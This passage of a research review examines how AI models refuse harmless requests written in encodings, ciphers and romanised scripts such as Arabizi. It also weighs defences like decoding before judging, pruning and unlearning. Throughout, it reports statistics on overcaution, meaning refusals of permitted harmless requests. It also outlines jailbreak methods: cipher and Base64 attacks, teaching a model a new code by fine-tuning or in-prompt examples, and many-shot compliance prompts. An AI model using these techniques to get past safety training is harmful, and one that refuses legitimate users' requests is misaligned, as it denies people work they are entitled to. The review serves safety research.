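The four models refused close to 100% of both harmful and harmless requests in encodings they could not read. A test with only harmful requests would therefore give them nearly perfect scores for being unable to decode the text. None of the models could read Base64, so the experiment offers no evidence on how a model that can read it would respond to a programmer who needs some decoded.

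This limits what the results imply about the harm to users who send harmless requests. Few people have an honest reason to write in homoglyphs, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all text written in them. If nobody sends harmless requests in a format, refusing the format harms no legitimate user. That argument may be good enough for homoglyphs, but it is much weaker for mathematical bold and does not work for Base64, which has many ordinary uses.

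The researchers used 100 requests of each kind, so they cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 15 refusals. They also chose their encodings and settings using the same 200 requests they report results on, so the exact figures may not hold for other requests. The difference between Llama and Qwen is too large for either problem to explain.

### Tests with half the requests missing

Researchers who study over-refusal have long tested both harmful and harmless requests, though in plain text. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, such as one about killing a person, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Without safety instructions, Mistral 7B fully refused only two of the safe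 questions, but it also complied with some of the most unsafe ones. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original instructions.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) includes a much larger set of safe prompts. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests, then rewrote each one into five versions meant to be borderline but harmless. Three other models voted on whether each version was safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, about 1,000 of which were especially likely to cause refusals, and the researchers added 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Across the 32 models they tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). For most of these models, much of the apparent safety came from refusing more prompts of both kinds.

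Neither test set contains encoded prompts. Every question in XSTest is a single English sentence, and Zhang and colleagues found no mention of encoding, ciphers, Base64, obfuscation or ASCII art in either paper. OR-Bench is also a poor test of role-play, because Cui and colleagues told the rewriting model not to present requests as fiction.

Most papers on encoded attacks don't test harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the request, and nine tested no harmless ones. The eleven came from a collection that Zhang and colleagues had put together themselves, so there may be exceptions elsewhere. Wei and colleagues used one harmless request in 2023, but only to check whether the model could still answer correctly.

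A model that refuses all encoded text can pass both kinds of test, because the over-refusal tests contain no encoded text and the attack tests contain only requests it should refuse. A developer relying on these scores would have no reason to notice the problem, and might make it worse by training the model to refuse more encoded attacks.

Developers of separate filter models have begun to count the harmless requests their filters flag. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that one such filter flagged 69 of 4,234 unaltered harmless requests in Russian (1.6%), but 500 of 3,599 altered ones (13.9%). The alterations included random capital letters and text typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language, an easy mistake for anyone who switches between Russian and English. During retraining, changes that reduced missed harmful requests in altered text repeatedly increased false alarms, and vice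 versa.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) classifies attacks and pairs each type with a harmless counterpart. For Base64, the harmless example asks the model to decode and display an encoded "Hello World". The harmless counterparts are useful, but the harmful Base64 example asks the model to *execute* what it decodes, so a filter could tell the two apart by that word without decoding the text. JailbreakBench matches harmful and harmless requests more closely, and tests of encoded text need similar matching.

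### Evidence from larger models

There seems to be no published measurement of the harm gap on encoded text for the most capable current models. The closest is a small experiment in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which the researchers later extended to OpenAI's GPT-5. They reworded 50 harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping the alarming words, then sent them in five ciphers. GPT-5 answered these correctly. It gave no harmful answers to the original requests in the same ciphers, although it gave a few when the researchers combined ciphers.

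This suggests that a capable model can distinguish harmful from harmless requests even in unfamiliar codes. But the result does not show a harm gap of nearly 1, because GPT-5 failed to decode many of the harmful requests, and a failure to decode is not a refusal. The worst result came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, which was marked as wrongly refusing 40% of the harmless requests in one cipher. Handa and colleagues found that the marking model had mislabelled some of these.

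Better evidence exists for plain text. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests came in sets of three that described the same kind of task but varied the protein, from an ordinary human one to one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They also calculated Youden's J, which, like the harm gap, compares refusals of the riskier requests with refusals of the benign ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky requests.

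Refusal rates can therefore misrank frontier models, as they did the small ones. The comparison with the harm gap is inexact, because many scientists have good reasons to work on dangerous pathogens, so refusing them is sometimes wrong.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models on prompts from ten public test sets in August 2026 and found little remaining over-refusal on the older sets. A good score on those sets therefore does little to distinguish current models.

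Tests of filters on encoded text can also mislead if the filter is accidentally given the original request instead of the disguised version, a mistake that some test software makes easy. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a text filter on 100 harmful requests that they had disguised as programming tasks or formal logic. It blocked 28 to 30 of the disguised requests, but 98 when given the originals. The mistake therefore makes the filter appear to block disguised requests that it would miss in real use.

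The same paper reports that, on Google's Gemini models, the combination of defences with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of matched harmless requests. Those requests were all in plain text, so the figures don't cover people whose harmless requests look encoded. The rise from about 29 blocked requests to 98 further supports letting filters decode text instead of refusing all encoded text.

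## Translation, spelling and lesser-used scripts: refusing a way of writing, or reading it first

Few people have an honest reason to write in homoglyphs, but millions write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the example "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"), which is Hindi that would usually be written in Devanagari script. Attackers can use such *romanised* text to get harmful requests past a model, since safety training probably contains little of it. But a model that refuses romanised text also refuses people who normally write this way.

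### Everyday writing that resembles a code

In some settings romanised text is more common than the standard script. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations from an Indian maternal-health charity, whose users are mostly pregnant women, mothers and other carers. They found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. A service like this that refused romanised text would turn away most of its Hindi and Telugu messages.

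Romanised Arabic, called *Arabizi*, dates from when phones did not properly support Arabic script. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers about it. Those who found it useful most often said that it was faster to type, or that they could mix languages without changing keyboards. Eight comments mentioned people who cannot read Arabic script, such as some Arabs living abroad. If a model refused Arabizi, these people could not switch to Arabic script. Respondents who said they used Arabizi less than before outnumbered those who said they used it more. The survey reached people mainly through social media and researchers' mailing lists, so it doesn't measure how common Arabizi is.

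Arabizi also looks like Leetspeak, a playful way of writing English with digits in place of some letters, which attackers use as a disguise. Arabizi writes some Arabic sounds as digits, so "my love" can be 7abibi. In Leetspeak a 7 usually stands for T, so a filter that undid Leetspeak would turn 7abibi into tabibi, which means "my doctor". The filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) converts Leetspeak and decodes several common encodings, but it also checks the original text, which limits the damage from a wrong conversion.

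### Refusals outside English

A developer might still want to restrict a model's languages if some make it much easier to attack. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models for this difference. They took 200 harmful English requests, replaced the harmful words with blanks, translated the result into 59 other languages and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms. Olmo 3.1, a model with 32 billion weights, gave unsafe answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones, so restricting it to English would leave attackers the language in which it was weakest.

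OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B each gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but gpt-oss-20b refused 32% of the harmless versions, while Qwen refused only 3.5%. On a second set of requests, in 44 languages, the refusal rates were 45% and 17%. The true rates of over-refusal are probably lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

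These figures do not show that the language caused the refusals, since a model may refuse the same requests in English. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested this more directly by changing the language of parts of 50 harmless prompts, and found no detectable effect on refusals in any of four models. The estimates ranged from 8 percentage points fewer refusals to 6 points more, and a test this small could have missed a moderate effect. So there is little evidence that models refuse harmless requests more often simply because the requests are not in English.

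There is better evidence that models understand some of these requests less well. Khullar and colleagues had models sort the charity's messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. The four best models wrongly labelled 12.8% of non-emergencies as having too little information when the messages were in the usual script, and 25.2% when they were romanised. For emergencies, the rate rose from 11.9% to 19.4%. A pregnant woman whose message gets this label may have to explain herself again before getting advice, though she has not been refused.

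Romanised text is not always harder for models. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) reports that models judged hate speech more consistently in Roman Urdu than in Urdu script, though this is based on very little data.

Filters have trouble with romanised text. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,049 test prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in Bangla mixed with other languages. Six general-purpose models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script "safe", and 63.4% of the romanised ones. Using each model's own labels to block harmful prompts reduced harmful answers by only about 5 percentage points. It also blocked 5% to 29% of a group of prompts that were offensive but deserved an answer. Two specialised filters stopped more harmful answers but blocked up to 63% of that group.

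Training a filter on the scripts people use worked much better. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on all three forms, and in each form it labelled at most 1% of unsafe prompts "safe". A version trained only on Bangla script scored 87 out of 100 at sorting prompts by risk in that script, but 39 on romanised text. Training on all three forms raised the romanised score to 84. Most of the harmless prompts were product complaints that the researchers had put into standard templates, so they were too easy to show how often the classifier would block ordinary users. The romanised text was also generated by software and may be more regular than what people type.

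Developers can also train the main model in more languages, but this sometimes increases over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on both harmful and harmless requests. In Apertus, a Swiss model with eight billion weights, unsafe answers fell from 10.3% to 1.4% and refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. In a small Olmo model, unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. The safety gains also extended to languages not in the training data.

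*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that training models to copy another model's refusals made every model in the experiment easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points.

### Refusing to translate or decode

Some refusals concern the task rather than the script. Models sometimes refuse to translate text that the user supplies, although the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec counted such refusals as a violation. Neuwinger and colleagues left blanks in their requests partly because safety-trained models are likely to refuse to translate a complete harmful request, even for people building a safety test.

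Content moderators have the same problem. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes a system that translates comments into English so that a classifier can check them for abuse. Llama 3 declined to translate some abusive comments, which are the ones the classifier is meant to detect. A model trained specially for translation refused less often in every language tested.

Earlier systems also refused ordinary sentences. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that in a standard translation test, GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations and Google's PaLM 2 for 0.12%. All the missing translations touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. One sentence about an apartment exploding set off a filter in Czech but not in Polish. These rates are low and the models are old, but someone translating the news would run into such sentences regularly.

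Researchers have paid less attention to refused spelling requests, but the matched pairs in *SingGuard-NSFA* include harmless requests of this kind, such as one to practise pronunciation in pinyin (Chinese in Latin letters) and a question, written with altered spacing, about nearby restaurants.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, examined models that refuse before working out what the user wants. They asked five models to decode and write out 78 harmless passages, 100 harmful requests and 100 openings of harmful answers, using nine ciphers. Decoding a harmful request does not carry it out, so they counted a refusal to decode one as over-refusal. They wanted models to decode the requests but withhold the harmful answers.

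On the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless passages exactly but only 64% of the harmful requests. GPT-4o decoded 90% and 76%, respectively. Some of the difference may arise because the harmless passages differed from the harmful requests in theme and form.

The researchers then tried several defences on GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of Caesar-cipher texts it decoded exactly with each one.

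| Defence | Harmless passages | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 76 | 95 |
| Filter that rejects improbable text | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama Guard, reading the input | 88 | 73 | 93 |
| Llama Guard, reading the output | 91 | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-4o checking its own output | 94 | 10 | 5 |

The filter against improbable text blocked almost everything in the cipher, harmful or harmless, and cut harmless decoding by 80 percentage points. It didn't catch Morse code, which GPT-4o decoded into harmful texts about as often as before. Llama Guard had almost no effect when it read the encoded input, but when it read the decoded output, it blocked most harmful texts without reducing harmless decoding.

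None of these defences did what Maskey and colleagues wanted, since those that withheld harmful answers also withheld harmful requests. That is a drawback for a moderator who needs to read a suspicious message. But refusing the whole cipher is a far bigger drawback, which is a good argument for judging text after decoding it.

### When a missing refusal is a misunderstanding

Tests of scripts and spellings can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that misreads a harmful request may neither refuse it nor help. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) separated these outcomes in ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion weights. She gave each model 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, and again in a rewritten form of each language.

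She chose the three rewritings to rule out different explanations. Arabizi is the form people actually use, but it has no standard spelling, so a model might fail only because it had seen too little of it. ITRANS uses a fixed table to write Hindi in Latin letters, so the original can be recovered exactly. Leetspeak is still English, so poor knowledge of the language can't explain a failure.

Another model sorted the 12,000 responses into four groups. The table gives the average percentages across the ten models.

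| Form of the request | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Arabizi | 25.4 | 64.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Devanagari | 92.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| ITRANS | 31.8 | 57.5 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| English | 98.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Leetspeak | 47.8 | 51.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Refusals fell by 68 percentage points between Arabic and Arabizi, but on-topic answers did not increase. The models mostly wrote about something else. An on-topic answer could still be a harmless safety warning, so a second judge checked all 548 on-topic answers for specific, usable harmful content and found it in 116, or 1.0% of all responses. No model's rate exceeded 4.5% on any rewriting or 5.0% in the usual scripts.

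If every missing refusal counted as a jailbreak, the success rate for Arabizi would be about 75%, but according to the per-model figures, fewer than 1% of the Arabizi responses contained specific harmful content. The main experiment cut answers off at 96 tokens, which could have hidden harmful details that came later. But when Bin Safi allowed 256 tokens in a smaller test of five models, the rate of such content was still at most 4.0% for every combination of model and rewriting.

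Larger models seem less likely to have trouble with the language of a request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of answers that a judge had marked as not harmful, though the requests were harmful. In models with 3 to 14 billion weights, only 40% of the audited Chinese and Hindi answers were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among larger open models and commercial ones, real refusals were the most common type of audited answer in every language.

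### Testing understanding without an answer

Bin Safi also tested whether the models could have understood the requests they misread. Refusals are a poor measure of this, because a model may or may not refuse a request regardless of whether it understands it. She therefore gave models a rewritten request with four possible meanings, labelled A to D, and asked which was right. She measured the probability the model gave to each letter as the next thing to write, rather than letting it write an answer, so it had no chance to refuse.

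The three wrong options were requests with similar wording and length. Small models often favour a particular letter, so she showed each of 50 requests four times, with the right option in a different position each time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. To check the format, she also asked the models to find an exact copy of a text among four options. Six of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting failed this check, and she excluded them.

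In all 12 remaining combinations, the model identified the meaning of the request more often than it either refused or answered it in normal use, by 22 to 80.5 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, for example, picked the right meaning for Arabizi requests 78.5% of the time but refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% of the same requests in Arabic script.

Some of that 78.5% may have come from matching letters and sounds between Arabizi and Arabic. With the options in English, Qwen3-4B scored 56.5%. It scored 97.5% when it matched requests in Arabic script to the same English options, so translating into English was not the difficulty. Choosing from four meanings is also easier than working one out unaided, so the test shows that a model can recover the meaning with help, but not that it does so in ordinary conversation.

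In a second test, six models converted ITRANS back to Devanagari. Five of them produced a recognisable version of at least 97% of the requests, where "recognisable" meant a character similarity of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models were more likely to refuse a request when they had identified its meaning, but they still refused only 18% of those requests, compared with 8% of the others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for assistants that handle images as well as text, which refused 50% of the harmful requests they understood and 24% of the rest.

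The same failure also affects people with harmless requests. Across the ten models, those that refused more of the harmful Arabizi requests also engaged with more of the harmless ones (a correlation of 0.96). A model that seems unsafe in Arabizi may be bad at reading it, and refusing all Arabizi would not help the people who write in it.

### Decoding before judging

In Bin Safi's remedy, the model first converts the request to its usual script, and the system then sends that version back to the model as a new request. This requires no retraining. She tried it with five models and all three rewritings, using 50 harmful requests for each of the 15 combinations. The table gives the percentage of requests refused in five of these combinations.

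| Model and rewriting | Rewritten request | After decoding | Usual script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, ITRANS | 34 | 86 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, Leetspeak | 16 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Arabizi | 10 | 20 | 82 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arabizi | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Leetspeak | 74 | 42 | 98 |

Refusals rose in 11 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The remedy tended to work better when the model decoded more accurately. ITRANS follows a fixed table, and all the models improved substantially on it. Arabizi is ambiguous, so three models gained only 6 to 10 percentage points and the other two got slightly worse.

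Bad decoding can turn a harmful word into a harmless one, and the model then answers a harmless question, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harm. After decoding, at most 2% of any model's answers to Arabizi requests contained specific harmful content. But Bin Safi acknowledges that an attacker who can corrupt the decoding can also defeat the defence.

The security benefit was small for these models because only 1.5% of their answers contained specific harmful content without the decoding step. Decoding mostly turned confused replies into refusals. Decoding might matter more for a model that reads a script well enough to give harmful help in it. The largest model, Gemma-3-27B, gave the most on-topic answers in Arabizi (14%) and the most with specific harmful content (4%). Bin Safi suggests that more capable models may have this problem more often, and that they would also need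 safety training in these scripts.

The extra step makes the model write out the whole request before answering, which takes time and computing power. Bin Safi did not measure how much, or try the remedy on harmless requests, so its effect on the harm gap is unknown. The model might also reply in Arabic script to someone who cannot read it, unless the system converts the answer back.

Khullar and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary users would benefit. They had GPT-4o convert the charity's romanised messages to the usual script before a model sorted them. GPT-4o's sorting score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 out of 100, and a Qwen model's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. The conversion recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to romanisation.

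Translating everything into English is less attractive than converting only romanised text to its usual script. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) translates every non-English prompt before checking it for attacks. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, translation helped with romanised messages, though slightly less than conversion did. For messages already in their usual script, translation lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.6 points and Qwen's by 3.1, a loss that converting only romanised text avoids.

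### Teaching a model to decode and apply a policy

A reasoning model can decode a request while reasoning, without a separate step. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early way to train such models to apply a safety policy before answering. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without safety examples. It then showed the model the relevant policy with each prompt and collected answers whose reasoning referred to that policy. Next, it removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so that the model learned to recall the rules. Finally, a second model that could see the policy scored the answers, and the first model learned from the scores.

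OpenAI illustrated the result with a request to o1, its reasoning model at the time. The user asked how to take payments that the police could not trace, but shifted every letter by 13 places and told the model not to show the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the question, compared it with the policy and refused. In principle, o1 could still answer a harmless question in the same code, which a blanket refusal of encoded text would prevent.

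One example does not show how reliably this works. OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless questions than earlier models. But it measured over-refusal with XSTest, whose questions are all in plain English, so the result does not cover harmless requests in code or romanised text.

Later research supports the idea that models can have safety knowledge they don't use. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, researchers generated several answers to each unfamiliar jailbreak and kept the best. The more answers they generated, the safer the best one was, which suggests that the models had the necessary knowledge but did not use it consistently. Bin Safi similarly found that models could often identify meaning when asked but did not act on it.

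Safety reasoning trained in English may not work as well in other languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* suggests that a model may learn to apply safety rules in English and then have to reason in the language of the prompt. It presents this explanation as an interpretation, not a proof, and recommends translating the reasoning examples as well as the prompts.

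A model can also reason its way to a refusal and then not give one. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a detector that reads a model's internal activity to estimate, at each point in the reasoning, how likely the model was to refuse. In some poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

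## Newly taught codes: experiments on whether a missing ability stays missing

A model cannot follow a harmful request written in a code it cannot read, which protected GPT-3.5 Turbo from Base64 jailbreaks in 2023. But a model can learn a new code. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured how learning one affects a model's refusals.

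The researchers invented a simple code that rewrites text by a fixed rule and tested it on GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. At first the model got every coded test question wrong and gave no harmful answers to 100 coded harmful requests. They then taught it the code through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. The table gives percentages before and after this training.

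| | Before: plain | Before: coded | After: plain | After: coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct | 79.3 | 0 | 62.7 | 53.0 |
| School science, correct | 90.7 | 0 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| Maths problems, correct | 85.7 | 0 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Harmful requests, harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 13.3 | 74.3 |

The model's inability to use the code had protected it completely, but now that it could do most of the tasks in code, it gave harmful answers to about three-quarters of the coded harmful requests.

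Confused replies do not explain the 74.3%. The researchers decoded each answer and counted it only if two other models both rated its harmfulness at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. A human who checked 100 of the coded answers agreed with the verdict on 96. The researchers also rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, for example replacing an article on trafficking endangered species with one on protecting them. The trained model carried out 99.0% of these in plain text and 98.3% in code.

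However, a tenth of the training examples were harmful requests and answers in the code, so the model may have learned both to read the code and to give harmful answers in it.

### Learning a code from harmless examples

To separate the effect of learning the code from that of harmful training examples, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on harmless examples only. The model then gave harmful answers to 40.3% of the coded requests and 1.7% of the plain ones, so learning the code was enough to cause the problem. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the figures rose to 79.7% and 5.3%.

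The size of the effect depends on the test. It was small in a set of harmful three-turn conversations, where the model trained on harmless examples failed 15.3% of the time in code and 12.7% in plain text.

Li and colleagues also added examples of refusals to the training data. Plain-text examples barely changed the harmful rate on coded requests, from 40.3% to 38.3%. When the same examples were in code, the rate fell to 8.3%, and the model did its other coded tasks as well as before. Because they chose the training data themselves, this is more direct evidence for mismatched generalisation than Wei and colleagues had in 2023.

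Teaching a model to refuse requests written in a code only works if the defender knows the code. Having the model decode a request before judging it helped with some rewritten scripts, and doesn't require a separate set of refusals for each script. Llama's rate of harmful responses fell to 14.3% when it was trained to write out each request in plain text before answering. But an attacker who controls the training would leave that step out.

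Measurements of Llama's internal activity suggest why its refusals did not carry over to coded requests. A detector trained on plain text used activity in the model's middle layers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but it scored only about 80% on coded requests, where chance is 50%. When the researchers copied activity from the plain version of each harmful request into the model as it processed the coded version, harmful answers fell from 52% to 2%. The model apparently could still refuse, but the coded requests triggered refusal only weakly. Detectors that read a model's activations, such as NeuroFilter, may lose accuracy on new codes for the same reason.

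### Teaching a code in the prompt

Most users cannot train a commercial model, but they can put examples in a prompt. Li and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini gave harmful answers to 2.3% of plain requests and 43.0% of coded ones. Claude gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests and 12.0% of the coded ones. Gemini did almost as well on the coded test questions as on the plain ones.

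A tenth of the examples in these prompts were harmful. When all the examples were harmless, Gemini answered 11% of the coded requests harmfully and Claude answered 28%. Oddly, Claude did worse without the harmful examples, and the researchers don't explain why. The test used only 100 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases are probably real because both models answered at most 1% of the plain requests harmfully.

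Other models resisted the coded requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant gave harmful answers to about 1% of them, and usually abandoned the code and refused in ordinary English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned an empty message marked as a refusal. The researchers attribute this to new filtering by the provider and left both Claude models out of their results.

If that filter was reacting to the format, it stopped a code that nobody could have put on a blocklist, which would be a real advantage of blanket refusal. But the prompts also contained harmful examples, so the filter may have detected those instead. Excluding the two models also left no measure of how many harmless coded requests they would refuse. Developers have since released more capable models, so the rates are poor estimates for current systems. It is still relevant that a model can learn a code during a conversation, after its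 developer has finished removing abilities from it.

### Inability that only looks complete

Test scores can mislead a developer who is checking whether an ability has been removed. Li and colleagues repeated the Llama training with corrupted versions of the code. When they deleted 40% of the characters, the model really could not read the text, and this protected it. It scored between 0% and 1.3% on the three coded tests and gave harmful answers to 0.7% of the coded requests.

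With stray extra characters at a rate of 30%, however, the model scored 1% or less on all three tests but still gave harmful answers to 45% of the harmful requests. A human reviewer read 100 of these answers and judged 37 to be coherent and specific to the request. A model has to read every number correctly to answer a maths problem, but it can often follow an open-ended request from the gist alone. A developer who relied on exam questions would have wrongly concluded that the model could no longer read the code.

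### Removing harmful answers instead of the code

Developers could instead leave the model able to decode and make it worse at producing harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by *pruning*, which means setting selected weights to zero.

To choose the weights, the researchers collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and estimated how much each weight contributed to them. They did this by multiplying the weight by its *gradient*, the rate at which the model's error on the harmful answer changes as the weight increases. For example, if a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −0.5, the product is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero would raise the error by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative products, except those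 that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

They then tested the models on 150 harmful requests in Base64, scoring each answer from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. They left out Llama 3.1 8B because it could not decode Base64. Pruning cut the share of answers scoring above 0.3 from 20.9% to 2.0% for Qwen2.5 14B, which could decode Base64, and from 17.8% to 3.1% for the 32B version. Base64 was not a very effective attack on these models even before pruning, but pruning stopped most of the attempts that had worked.

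Pruning also worked on channels it had not been designed for. When the researchers translated the requests into other languages and added a role-play instruction, the average harm score of the 32B model fell from 0.337 to 0.002. The main attraction of the approach is that the defender has to specify what counts as a harmful answer, but not what form a request might take.

Pruning worked less well when the prompt contained hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. Llama's score fell only from 0.425 to 0.239, though both Qwen models ended near zero. Newly taught codes also depend on long prompts full of examples, so Llama's result is a reason for caution. Orgad and colleagues did not test whether pruning works against a newly taught code.

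Pruning preserved most general abilities. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for Qwen 14B. The damage was much greater on harmless requests close to subjects the models had learned to refuse. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen 14B still answered nearly all of them, but began 73% of its answers with an apology.

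Content moderators would also have trouble with the pruned models. When asked to analyse why a request was harmful, Qwen 14B refused 99% of the time, compared with 1% before pruning. It still had the knowledge, because it could usually give a reasonable explanation if the researchers wrote the first few words. Pruning therefore replaces one kind of over-refusal with another, since the models still decode Base64 but refuse some requests about money or online abuse.

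Removing a general ability without affecting others may be harder than removing harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method to remove factual knowledge, the models' ability to produce harmful answers fell at about the same rate, so the method could not separate the two. They did not try to remove decoding, so it is unclear whether it would behave like factual knowledge or like harmful answers.

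Pruning is also partly reversible. Further training on 30 harmful examples restored much of the models' ability to give harmful answers, although some of the new answers looked like instructions but had no usable content. Even training on harmless examples weakened the protection, leaving the pruned 32B model with an average harm score of 0.153, not far below the 0.224 of an unpruned model given the same training. Orgad and colleagues present their results as insight into how models work rather than as a defence ready for use.

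### How quickly removed abilities return

Most research on *unlearning*, the removal of knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, concerns dangerous knowledge rather than decoding. Removal after training usually doesn't last. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few relevant examples fully restored the knowledge that several methods had removed. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), researchers removed a deceptive behaviour using a method designed to resist retraining. One model was deceptive in only about 4% of tests after ten training examples, but in more than 83% after 25.

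More selective removal does less harm to a model's other abilities, but it isn't permanent either. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) cut a Qwen model's average score on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from 62.1% to 38.9%, while keeping 95.8% of its general performance. Their method slowed relearning, but enough further training partly restored the knowledge.

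A model can also appear to resist relearning because the removal damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes retraining 11 versions of a Llama model from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. Two versions that otherwise still worked regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little because the removal had ruined the whole model. Any claim that a removal is permanent therefore needs evidence that the model still works.

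Removal lasts longer when developers do it during pretraining. The simplest method is *filtering*, which leaves documents on a subject out of the training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents and periodically added training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of them. It measured how much medical text an attacker would need to retrain the model until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the results in millions of tokens for the smallest and largest models.

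| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1,030 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

In the larger model, relearning after suppression took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone, and suppression barely worsened general text prediction. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train that model, so an attacker would still need far less text than to train a model from scratch.

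Estimates of how much training it takes to restore filtered knowledge vary widely. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology text to catch up, or 92 million if they also left out related subjects. Undoing their own method, which sets reserved parts of the model to zero, took about as long. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted most attacks using up to 300 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi needed only 0.10 million tokens for their largest filtered model. The studies used different models and data, and *Deep Ignorance* measured success with test questions instead of text prediction. Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the fastest training settings they could find. Their low figure shows the risk of assuming that attackers will train inefficiently.

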